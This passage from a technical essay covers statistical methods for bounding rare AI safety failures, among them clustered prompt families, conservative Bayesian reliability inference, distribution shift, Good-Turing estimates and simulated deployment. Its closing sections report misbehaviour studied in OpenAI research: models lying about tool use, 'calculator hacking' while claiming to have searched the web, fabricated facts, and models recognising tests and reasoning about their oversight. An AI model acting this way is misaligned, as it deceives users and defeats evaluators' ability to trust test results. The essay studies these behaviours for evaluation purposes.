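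The bound depends heavily on the missing correlation. Health researchers typically find low correlations. *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation from primary care research* (2004) gives a median of 0.010 over 1,039 variables. At that value, the beta-binomial bound for the standard test is 0.037%, barely above the bound for independent prompts, but it rises to 1.0% at the correlation of about 0.9 implied by De Silva and colleagues.

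### Substitutes for the missing correlation

If a grader scores answers from 0 to 1, the scores may vary even when no answer reaches the threshold for failure. The tester can then calculate ρ from these near misses, using the same model and prompts. This is probably the best direct evidence available, but it depends on near misses clustering in the same way as failures. If the model flatly refuses every prompt, the scores won't vary either. The grader can also add correlation by scoring every answer to one template a little too harshly.

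A tester can estimate the correlation ρ by running the same prompt families on a weaker or earlier model that fails more often. However, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* found no apparent relation between the correlation and a model's size or family, which suggests that one model is a poor guide to another. Safety training may also make the remaining failures more clustered than the earlier model's, if it removes scattered failures more easily than whole blind spots. Taking the highest ρ from several models is safer than taking the average, but the new model's ρ could still be higher.

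ρ can be estimated from milder failures, such as rude or slightly unsafe answers, which are common enough to measure. In medicine, substituting the ρ of a more common outcome would usually overstate ρ, which is the safer error. In *Intraclass correlation coefficient and outcome prevalence are associated in clustered binary data*, Gulliford, Adams and colleagues (2005) found that in British general practices the predicted ρ fell from 0.075 for outcomes affecting 40% of patients to 0.008 for those affecting 1%. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance*, a study of severe complications of pregnancy, shows a broadly similar pattern, with a ρ of 0.248 for postpartum haemorrhage (prevalence 12.5%) and 0.005 for uterine rupture (prevalence 0.3%).

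Extending this trend to AI failures would be risky. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, extrapolating from the general-practice figures would put ρ near 0.0001, and the tester would conclude that families hardly matter. Chatfield and Farewell suggest an even lower limit for health data, with a rule of thumb that ρ rarely exceeds the prevalence. In the example population, ρ is 10,000 times the prevalence. Their rule assumes that risk is spread fairly evenly, which is reasonable for clinics treating similar patients. But a language model can have a narrow trigger that makes one family of prompts dangerous without affecting the others. Kim and colleagues' arithmetic tests even provide slight evidence of the opposite trend, with rarer failures clustering more.

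The worst-case bound of 1.5% requires no estimate of ρ. If a family has failure probability p, all m of its prompts pass with probability (1 − p)^m, which is at most 1 − p. A family of fifty prompts that all pass is therefore at least as strong evidence as one independent prompt that passes, and 200 such families drawn at random from the traffic are at least as strong evidence as 200 independent prompts, whatever the correlation.

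To claim a tighter upper bound on the failure rate, the tester must justify a limit on the share of prompts that fail in any one family. If no family fails on more than 20% of its prompts, the bound falls from 1.5% to 0.30%. Families that fail more often are easier to catch once sampled, but fewer of them are needed to reach a given overall failure rate, so the test is more likely to miss them all.

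Animal health surveys state such assumptions openly. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* assumes that 5% of herds are infected and that 30% of the animals in an infected herd carry the virus. Testing nine animals per herd then gives a 96% chance of detecting an infected herd, and testing 62 herds gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Anyone who doubts the 30% can redo the calculation. *A meta-analysis-guided sampling plan*, for fourteen livestock diseases in India, uses the same two-stage approach with villages and animals, and takes its assumed prevalence from earlier studies. AI evaluators could state an assumed failure rate within a hazardous family in the same way, although they have far fewer earlier studies to draw on.

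### Where one family ends

All these calculations assume that families are independent of each other, so the tester's grouping matters as much as ρ. If a tester split each of the 200 families in two and treated the halves as independent, the all-or-nothing bound would drop from 1.5% to 0.75% with no new prompts. Merging the 200 families into 20 broad topics would instead raise the bound to 14%.

Surveys have the same problem when people are grouped into households and villages. *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?* notes that a trait of the village itself, such as its size, has a ρ of 1, while traits of households and individuals have a lower ρ. Similarly, prompts that share a jailbreak template count as one trial if the template alone determines whether the model complies, and as more than one if the subject of the request also matters.

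Broad groups are the cautious choice because they allow for correlation between the narrower groups inside them, but they give a weaker bound. Grouping by topic alone can also fail, since one trick may work across many topics and so correlate failures in families that look unrelated. A tester can try several groupings (by topic, template, language and source, for example) on near misses or milder failures to see which ones show strong correlation. As with the cut-off in a zero-failure test, the tester should choose the grouping before seeing the results, or report the highest bound among those tried.

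### How the clustered model performs in simulations

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* compared methods on simulated benchmarks with known true accuracy. It drew 100 accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. In the clustered version, each group of questions had its own accuracy, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall one. Ordinary and clustered standard errors, the bootstrap, and the methods that ignored clustering all gave intervals that contained the true accuracy too rarely. Only a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial, which treated both the accuracy and the degree of clustering as unknown, had correct coverage at every size.

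That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Bayesian analysis used the distributions that generated the data as its prior, which mathematically guarantees that a correctly computed interval has the right coverage on average. In the paper's more informative tests, which used mismatched priors, coverage was generally no worse than that of the standard-error methods, and often better. Still, the experiments hardly test rare failures, because with accuracies drawn uniformly, only about one simulated model in a thousand fails less than 0.1% of the time.

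Putting a prior on the clustering doesn't supply the missing information either. The paper's prior puts half its probability on values of ρ above 0.59. For a clean standard test, it gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.8%, which is nine times the beta-binomial bound at ρ = 0.1, and the difference comes entirely from the prior.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), which reports later simulations, also advises against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. In those simulations, an earlier Bayesian method for comparing two models on the same questions deteriorated beyond about 125 items, so a method that performs well at one size may not perform well at another. Before relying on any of these methods, a tester should simulate failure rates near the one of interest, including populations that contain a few families with very high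 failure rates.

### More families or more paraphrases

Testers can avoid much of the uncertainty about ρ by spreading prompts over more families. The table gives 95% bounds for a test with no failures on 10,000 prompts, divided into families in different ways.

| Design | Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.1 | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.1 | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 families of 200 | 0.208% | 0.624% | 5.8% |
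| 200 families of 50 | 0.086% | 0.177% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 families of 10 | 0.043% | 0.057% | 0.30% |
| 2,000 families of 5 | 0.036% | 0.042% | 0.15% |
| 10,000 families of 1 | 0.030% | 0.030% | 0.03% |

The bound doesn't depend on ρ when each family has one prompt, but with fifty prompts per family it varies seventeenfold depending on the assumptions. Adding families also lowers the bound more than adding paraphrases. Doubling the standard test to 20,000 prompts by writing more paraphrases lowers the beta-binomial bound from 0.086% to 0.065%, while doubling the number of families lowers it to 0.043%. In the all-or-nothing case, extra paraphrases don't lower the bound at all.

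Adding a new family usually takes more work than adding paraphrases, because someone has to find or write a different kind of request, while a language model can reword an existing one with almost no effort. Even so, testing fifty prompts per family is rarely worthwhile. Suppose the model fails on 20% of the prompts in a hazardous family. If adding a family takes as much work as ten extra prompts, testing seven prompts per family finds a hazardous one with the least work. If it takes as much work as a hundred extra prompts, the best number is about fifteen.

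## Being unsure whether the tests are independent

A tester who knows which prompts belong together can correct for clustering, or at least calculate the worst case. But often the tester has only a list of results that might not be independent. Reliability engineers who assess reactors and self-driving cars have the same problem, and some of them include this doubt in their calculations. Surprisingly, even a small doubt about independence can make confidence in a system fall as it passes more tests.

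### The least favourable prior

A full Bayesian assessment requires a complete prior, such as the Beta distributions used earlier, but few assessors could defend every detail of one. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the method finds the lowest confidence that any of them would give after the test.

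Suppose an assessor is 75% sure that a system's failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and wants to claim that it is no higher than 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts the 75% at exactly 1 in 100,000, because a clean test is less likely there than at any lower rate. It puts the other 25% just above 1 in 10,000, because a clean test is more likely there than at any other unacceptable rate. After 10,000 independent tests without a failure, the two possibilities have weights of

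0.75 × 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.679 and 0.25 × 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.092.

The confidence is 0.679/(0.679 + 0.092), or 88%, and every other prior that fits the 75% belief gives at least as much.

The assessor doesn't have to believe this prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that it gives the most cautious reading of the evidence that the stated beliefs allow. They stress that the result is conservative only relative to the claim, the data and the statistical model. The 88% assumes independent tests, so it could be too high if the tests are dependent.

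Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) similarly use ranges of priors for language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They too assume independent tasks, each in a new chat session, and say that agents whose tasks share memory need a different model.

### The Klotz model

The simplest way to relax independence is to let each result depend on the one before. In a model that Klotz published in 1973, x is the probability that any given test fails, and λ is the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. Call the probability that a failure follows a pass q. Since x is the same at every point in the sequence, x and λ determine q. A test can fail after a failure, with probability xλ, or after a pass, with probability (1 − x)q, so

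x = xλ + (1 − x)q, which gives q = (1 − λ)x/(1 − x).

A clean run of n tests begins with a pass, which has probability 1 − x. Each of the other n − 1 tests then has to pass after a pass, with probability 1 − q. The probability of the whole run is

L(x, λ; n) = (1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n − 1).

If λ equals x, the previous result doesn't affect the next one, and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. Failures cluster when λ is higher than x and tend to be isolated when it is lower. If λ = 1, every result matches the first, so the probability of seeing no failures is 1 − x, however many tests are run.

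### Confidence that rises and then falls

Salako and Zhao (2022) combined the two ideas in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. They used a target failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand, taken from the hard-wired secondary protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The station's software-based primary system had a target of 1 in 1,000.

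In one example, three assessors have different Beta priors for the failure probability. The priors all have a mean of 1 in 10,000, but the assessors' initial confidence that the system meets the target is about 60%, 63% and 83%. Each assessor gives a 5% probability to positive dependence between tests, 5% to negative dependence and 90% to independence. The assessors don't specify how strong the dependence would be or which failure rates would go with it, so the method uses the least favourable assumptions. It assumes that positive dependence has its maximum strength, λ = 1, and occurs in systems that miss the target, while negative dependence has λ = 0 and occurs in systems that meet the target.

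Under independence, confidence climbs towards certainty, and all three assessors are more than 99.9% confident after 100,000 clean tests. With the doubts included, Salako and Zhao's formula gives these figures:

| Clean tests | Beta(2, 20,000) | Beta(1, 10,000) | Beta(0.1, 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 63% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 79% | 92% |
| 20,000 | 76% | 83% | 93% |
| 100,000 | 36% | 65% | 93% |
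| 1,000,000 | 1% | 17% | 91% |

For the first two assessors, confidence peaks after around 20,000 failure-free tests and then drops. The second assessor's confidence is back at its starting level after about 106,000. Salako and Zhao prove that in this set-up confidence eventually falls to zero if the assessor gives any weight to positive dependence. The doubt about negative dependence has no visible effect on confidence.

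The third assessor's confidence also falls, but too slowly to matter much in practice. This assessor's prior gives a lot of weight to failure rates very close to zero, which can explain even a very long clean run.

### Why a clean run can count against the tests

A long run of tests with no observed failures may mean that the system is very reliable, or that the tests can't reveal its failures. Salako and Zhao mention two ways the tests can fall short: the test cases may be too easy, or the checker may miss failures. Bayesian updating shifts probability towards whichever explanation made the run more likely.

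If the tests are independent, the second assessor's probability of a million clean tests, averaged over the prior, is 10,000/(10,000 + 1,000,000), or about 1%. Even a system that fails once in 100,000 demands would pass a million independent tests only about once in 22,000 attempts. If λ is 1 and the failure rate is just above the target, the probability of a million clean tests is 99.99%. Multiplying the initial weights by these probabilities leaves this second case with nearly all of its 5% and reduces the other 95% to about 1%. The odds are now about five to one that the tests are uninformative and the system misses the target.

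The fall in confidence therefore reflects doubt about the tests more than a problem with the system. The example population's failure rate of 2 in 100,000 easily meets the target. Yet if 100,000 independent prompts happened to produce no failures, the second assessor's confidence would have fallen from its peak of 83% to 65%. The sensible response is to look for evidence that the tests can detect failures, since running more of the same tests would lower confidence further.

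### Prompt families as runs of failures

The Klotz model can reproduce the worst case for prompt families, in which each family of fifty fails entirely or not at all. Suppose the tester runs the standard test one family at a time. After a failure, the next prompt belongs to the same family 49 times out of 50, so λ is about 0.98. Runs of failures in the model then last 1/(1 − λ) tests on average, which is 50, the size of a family.

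To find the 95% bound after 10,000 clean tests, set the probability of the run to 0.05:

(1 − x) × [1 − 0.02x/(1 − x)]^9,999 = 0.05, so x ≈ 1.5%.

This matches the bound from 200 independent families. A new run of failures can start at any test, but with probability only about 0.02x, so 10,000 tests are about as likely to include one as 200 independent tests are to include a failure.

The match no longer holds when a hazardous family fails only part of the time. In the example population, a failure in the standard test is followed by another about 20% of the time. With λ = 0.2, the Klotz bound is 0.037%, slightly above the 0.03% for independent prompts, whereas the correct bound for families of this kind is 0.30%. The Klotz bound is too low because its model uses only the last result. After one pass, the model gives the next prompt no higher a chance of failure than any other, even though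 the test may still be in the middle of the hazardous family.

The model also depends on the order of the results. If the tester shuffled the 10,000 prompts, neighbouring results would look almost independent, but the test would still cover only 200 families. The model therefore suits separate prompts less well than systems that carry something over from one test to the next, such as a vehicle in bad weather or an agent with a memory. An assessor who uses it for prompts should choose λ from the family structure rather than estimate it from the order of the results.

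### How much depends on perfect dependence

Confidence falls to zero only because the method allows λ to be exactly 1. If the second assessor could rule out any λ above 0.98, confidence would still drop to about 53% after roughly half a million clean tests. It would then recover, reaching about 98% after 3 million, because an unacceptable system would eventually fail a test even at λ = 0.98. A defensible upper limit on λ therefore helps a great deal, as a limit on the share of prompts that fail in any one family did for the clustered bound.

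The prior matters as well. Salako and Zhao reported preliminary results in which the independent and conservative calculations agreed much better, even after very many tests, if the assessor gave some probability to the system having no faults at all. They worked this out in a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022). A fault-free system passes every test, so a long clean run can't count against it. If the probability of a fault-free system is θ, the probability of positive dependence is φ and the target is b, confidence rises towards

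θ/[θ + (1 − b)φ].

With θ at 70%, φ at 5% and a target failure rate of 1 in 10,000, confidence that the system meets the target can't exceed 93%. More tests without failures can't raise that limit, because a faulty system would also pass them if the tests were unable to reveal its faults.

Simple reactor protection software might be free of faults, but a failure rate of exactly zero is much harder to defend for a language model that picks its words at random. The third assessor's prior shows that putting a lot of weight on extremely low rates works nearly as well as putting it on zero for any test of realistic size, but the assessor would have to justify that weight too.

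High confidence levels are especially sensitive to doubt about independence. In one of the companion paper's examples, 100,000 clean tests support a 99% bound of 4.7 in 100,000 if they are independent. An initial doubt of about a third of one per cent raises the bound to 1 in 10, some 2,000 times higher. This happens because the clean run about triples the probability that the tests were useless, bringing it to about 1%, which is all the doubt a 99% claim allows.

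Finally, the model assumes that the overall failure probability stays constant. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects that a car's accident risk varies with roads and weather. In Popov's invented examples, conservative inference with a single accident rate can be more optimistic than a calculation that gives each driving condition its own rate. Even driving without an accident can leave the assessor more pessimistic than before. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, accept that the guarantee holds only for the evidence and statistical model used. They also found the same rise and fall of confidence in a model with two types of failure, so it isn't limited to Klotz's version.

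### When the tests do find failures

The companion paper also covers tests with failures. The probability of a sequence is the product of one factor for the first result and one for each pair of consecutive results: q for a pass followed by a failure, λ for two failures in a row, 1 − λ for a failure followed by a pass, and 1 − q for two passes in a row. A single failure followed by a pass rules out perfect dependence, because the factor 1 − λ is zero when λ is 1.

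As a result, a series of tests with one failure can support more confidence in a low failure rate than a series with none. Suppose an assessor gives 70% to a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and 25% to a rate of 1 in 10,000, both with independent tests. The remaining 5% goes to a rate of 1 in 10,000 with whatever positive dependence fits the results best. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the assessor is 84% confident in the lower rate. If there is one isolated failure among the 100,000, the assessor is 99% confident. The failure shows that the tests can detect something, and one failure is the number expected at the lower rate.

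Salako and Zhao apply the idea to self-driving cars, with a target of one fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States. Confidence that the cars meet this target eventually declines, as before, if they have no fatal events, but Salako and Zhao report that it eventually approaches certainty if they have a few. Each extra failure greatly increases the mileage required, and consecutive failures increase it more than isolated ones.

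However, their likelihood doesn't seem to guarantee that recovery. The failure excludes λ = 1 but not values just below it, and the best-fitting value moves closer to 1 as the test grows. In the example with the 70% prior, one isolated failure in a million tests brings confidence back down to 54%, with a best-fitting λ of 0.98. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a million tests should produce ten failures, so one is again suspiciously few. After 2 million tests, confidence is close to zero. An assessor can prevent this by giving weight to still lower failure rates or by limiting λ, as with clean tests.

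Some combinations of beliefs make further testing pointless. If the failures are isolated and the assessor's doubt about positive dependence is at least as large as their initial confidence that the system is very reliable, conservative confidence is zero no matter how many tests follow. The same happens after consecutive failures if the doubt about negative dependence is at least that large. Salako and Zhao advise such assessors to find stronger evidence before they test.

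The type of failure can matter as much as the number. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper considers a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. An assessor may be unable to rule out that an acceptable monitor would almost never fail in one of these ways. In that case, a single failure of that type permanently reduces conservative confidence to zero, even if the tests are independent. If the assessor can set a minimum probability for each type of failure, confidence can recover. But in one case recovery takes about 10 trillion further classifications without a failure, roughly a thousand times as many as one would calculate by ignoring the type of failure.

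## What the test cannot see: missing prompts, unlike traffic and faulty graders

Even if the test prompts are independent of one another, they may not resemble the queries that users will send. A test that finds no failures bounds the failure rate only over the distribution that supplied its prompts, and only for failures that its grader can recognise. Applying the bound to deployment requires evidence that more tests of the same kind don't provide.

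### When use differs from the test

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 independent prompts from the example population's traffic and finds no failures, which happens 82% of the time. The bound of 0.03% is correct, since the true rate is 0.002%. After release, the trick behind the hazardous family becomes popular, and the family grows from 1 in 10,000 queries to 1 in 100. The unchanged model now fails on 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2% of queries, nearly seven times the bound. At a million queries a day, failures rise from 20 to 2,000 a day.

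A tester can allow for such changes by assuming that no kind of query is more than M times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most M times the rate in the test. In this case M is 100, so the bound rises from 0.03% to 3%. If a kind of query had no chance of appearing in the test, such as requests involving a tool the model didn't yet have, no finite M exists and the test gives no bound on failures on those queries.

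### Reweighting by known shares

Sometimes the tester knows how the test differs from use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses the opposite mix measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated this figure by weighting the accuracy for each animal by its real share.

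The same applies to failures. Divide the traffic into groups, called strata, and let w_k be the share of traffic in stratum k and μ_k the failure rate within it. Then

μ = Σ w_k μ_k.

After a clean test, every estimated μ_k is zero, so the weighted estimate is zero too. A bound has to start from the rule of three. If the test took n_k independent prompts from stratum k, a clean result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any failure rates for which the expected number of failures, Σ n_k μ_k, is at most about 3. The worst case puts all of those failures in the stratum with the most traffic per test prompt, which gives

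μ ≤ 3 × max(w_k/n_k).

If the test matches the traffic, w_k/n_k is 1/n in every stratum and the bound is 3/n as before. But suppose coding questions make up 20% of traffic and only 100 of the 10,000 test prompts. The bound is then 3 × 0.2/100 = 0.6%, twenty times higher, and more prompts on other subjects won't lower it. (Testers may have good reason to depart from the traffic's proportions, as importance sampling does by oversampling risky strata.)

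Reweighting corrects the shares of the strata but not differences within them. If the popular trick in the example works on coding questions, the failure rate in the coding stratum can rise even if its share of traffic stays the same. Wiesbrock proposes subdividing the strata until all cases in each one are likely to have the same failure rate, but concedes that this is hardly possible to do systematically. Wiesbrock's application is obstacle detection for trains, where an engineer can list the kinds of weather, track and signal and estimate how often each occurs. A chatbot developer can measure each topic's share from logs, but the most important strata are defined by triggers that nobody has found yet.

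### How much traffic lies in families never sampled

A tester can estimate the share of traffic in families that the test never drew. The *Good-Turing estimate* of this share is N₁/n, where n is the number of draws and N₁ is the number of families drawn exactly once. The method comes from Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose that 30 of the standard test's 200 draws land on families that come up only once, and the other 170 land on families that come up at least twice. The estimated share of traffic in families the test never sampled is then 30/200, or 15%.

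This works because we can treat each draw in turn as the last one. A draw would then have revealed a new family only if its family came up nowhere among the other 199. That is true of the families that came up only once, which account for 30 of the 200 draws, or 15%. A family with traffic share p contributes p(1 − p)^(n − 1) to the expected value of N₁/n and p(1 − p)^n to the expected unseen share. The estimate is therefore too high on average, but by less than 1/n, which is half a percentage point here.

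For its error in a single test, Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, describe an approximate 95% interval:

N₁/n ± 1.96 × √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n,

where N₂ is the number of families drawn exactly twice. With N₂ = 10, the margin is 6.9 percentage points and the interval runs from 8% to 22%. If every family comes up at least three times, the interval shrinks to zero, the same defect that clustered standard errors have after a clean test. When N₁ + 2N₂ is below 4, Chang and colleagues switch to an interval based on the Poisson distribution, whose upper limit with no families seen once is about 3.7/n, or 1.8% for 200 draws. This combination worked well in their simulations.

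A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution of families is much weaker. The earliest such guarantee, from 2000, is useless below about 5,000 draws because its margin of error exceeds 100 percentage points. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a sharper inequality. After n draws, the probability that the unseen share exceeds its average by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²n). For 200 draws and an error probability of 2.5%, ε is 14 percentage points. A standard inequality adds another 19 points for chance variation in the number of families seen once. The unseen share is then at most 48% with 95% confidence. Very small estimates need particular caution because, as *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes, no estimator is reliably accurate in relative terms for every distribution.

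The estimate that 15% of traffic comes from unseen families is consistent with the worst-case bound of 1.5% on the failure rate from 200 clean families, because unseen families can be harmless. If dangerous families made up much more than 1.5% of traffic, the random draws would probably have included one. The Good-Turing estimate becomes more useful when the test finds failures and the developer fixes them. A zero-failure bound would then require new prompts. But if the fixes work throughout the sampled families and cause no new failures, all remaining failures are in unseen families, so the failure rate is at most the unseen share.

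The estimate also depends on how the tester defines a family. If every differently worded prompt counts as its own family, each family appears once and the estimated unseen share is 100%. If the tester sorts prompts into ten broad topics, the estimate will be close to zero, even though an untested trick could make the model fail in all ten.

### Residual risk in software fuzzing

Software testers use this estimate for *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any crash it. *STADS* (2018), by Marcel Böhme, treats each path an input can take through the program's code as a species and each input as a caught animal. The *residual risk* is the probability that the next input triggers an undiscovered bug. Such an input has to do something new, so the residual risk is at most the *discovery probability*, the chance that the next input belongs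 to a new species.

In one example, a fuzzer ran an image-processing library for 12 hours and generated 63.6 million inputs. Of the paths those inputs took through the program, 447 were taken only once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447/63,600,000, or 7 in a million. After a day and 125 million inputs, it had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. No input had crashed the program, so without the estimate the tester would have had no measure of progress towards a safe stopping point.

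Böhme says the estimate covers only inputs that this fuzzer can generate, and that the fuzzer mustn't change its strategy in response to what it finds. The fuzzer in the example did adapt, and its code coverage rose from 70.5% after 10 minutes to 83.3% after 15, against a forecast of 71.7%. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* argues that testers can't estimate residual risk directly in adaptive campaigns, but can still use the discovery probability as an upper bound if they estimate it with suitable methods. Red-teaming is also adaptive and has the same difficulty.

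Counting is harder when one input belongs to several species. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) describe an imaginary program in which the hundredth run enters a rarely visited part of the code and touches about a thousand new pieces of it. Dividing the number of pieces seen only once by the number of runs gives 10.2, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece. Here that is 3 out of 100, for an estimate of 3%. On real programs, their method reduced the median error to a fifth. A tester who labels each prompt by topic, language and trick should count the prompts that have at least one label seen only once, rather than the labels.

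In fuzzing, an instrumented program records which path each input took, but someone testing a language model has to guess which prompts trigger the same behaviour.

### Simulating a deployment with past conversations

The most direct way to make a test resemble real use is to take its prompts from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, picked user messages at random, and removed everything after each one. The new model then wrote the next reply. The researchers used an automated audit to search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and a grading model to count known kinds. After release, they ran the same graders on real conversations with the new model to see how accurate the test's forecasts had been.

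They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5 and three successors. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, 11 of them disallowed or harmful content, such as help with violent crime, and nine of them misaligned conduct, such as lying about the use of tools. These figures compare some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with its real rates and with those of its predecessor, GPT-5.2, all per 100,000 replies:

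| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all the forecasts, the median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

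The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before. Among the 13 cases where a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they produced no failures in any of the models and so predicted no change. Nobody knows before release which rates will change that much, so the comparison over all 27 cases is fairer. The simulation was right in 20 of those and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

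The simulation did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories (8 of the 11 with large changes, but only 3 of the other 9), and its average score was slightly worse. For the rates themselves, it was more accurate than estimates based on the Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories. The statistical evidence for this advantage is modest (p = 0.047) and depends on forecasts that the researchers revised after GPT-5.4's release, though before they looked at the outcomes. With their original forecasts, the p-value was 0.13.

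#### Sources of error

The largest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 21 times too low. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran simulations in which GPT-5.4 answered prompts from its own deployment. The model and the source of the prompts are then the same as in real use, so any gap between the simulated and real replies comes from flaws in the simulated environment, such as unrealistic tools. A gap between simulations with old and new prompts comes from changes in what users ask. Flaws in the environment caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

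Tools are hard to simulate because their responses depend on the state of the outside world, but giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate study of about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff used coding agents, the researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They then gave a third model a real session and a simulated one and asked it which was real. At first it chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

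Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and 63.9% of the time the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would behave better. This is useful for roughly ranking common failures. A factor of 2.44 is also small compared with the uncertainty in most of the bounds above, though the average covers only failures common enough to measure.

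#### How rare a failure the method can find

Picking messages at random from hundreds of thousands of conversations avoids the main weakness of the standard test, which samples only 200 families. In the example population, 200,000 such messages would produce an average of four failures, with only a 2% chance of none. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

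Finding an unknown kind of failure takes more data than counting a known one. After release, the researchers searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed their audit would notice any behaviour that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 0.00286% would occur 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. They therefore put the detection threshold at about 0.003%, with 95% confidence even if there were up to ten new kinds to find. The example population's failure rate of 0.002% is slightly below this threshold, but its failures would still have an 89% chance of occurring at least ten times.

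The weak point is the assumption that the audit detects everything that occurs ten times. The evidence for it is that the audit, run on a simulation of the earlier GPT-5.1, would have detected calculator hacking before release, but that is a single, fairly common behaviour.

The sample is still far too small for the gravest harms. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would be unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million. The chance is about 10%, and showing that the failure rate is no higher than one in 10 million would take about 30 million conversations without a failure. The main study also left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and queries sent by other companies' software, so its results put no bound on failures there.

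### Models that recognise tests

Even a test with the right prompts will give misleading results if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own earlier work came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real ChatGPT use and 5.1% of those from simulated deployment.

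The researchers also monitored the model's written reasoning, which mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of cases in real use, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests. Reasoning about how the model was being overseen, which they call metagaming, appeared in 0.12% of real cases and 62% to 76% of those tests. On all three measures, the simulated deployment's rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use.

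A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily behave better because of it. Many of the tests were recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions, and the model may answer these exactly as it would otherwise. But monitors judged that awareness of being tested affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments, so the risk that it behaves better when tested isn't purely theoretical.

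The possible effect on a bound is easy to calculate. Suppose the model recognises a fraction h of the test prompts on which it would fail in use, and behaves well on those. A test prompt then produces a failure with probability (1 − h)μ, and a clean test gives the bound

μ ≤ 3/[n(1 − h)].

If h is 98.9%, 10,000 clean prompts give the same bound as 110 would if h were zero, so the bound rises from 0.03% to 2.7%. The bound hardly changes if h is 5.1%, and the test gives no bound if h is 100%.

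Test recognition also makes all the results depend on one shared cause, which is whether the model tends to behave well when it detects a test. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that a model is safe, a 5% chance that it fails on 1 in 1,000 queries everywhere, and a 5% chance that it fails that often in use but never in a test. Ten thousand test prompts without a failure almost rule out the second possibility and raise the probability that the model is safe to 94.7%. Further prompts without a failure then add almost nothing, because a model that never fails in a test would also pass them. A second benchmark doesn't help if the model recognises that one too.

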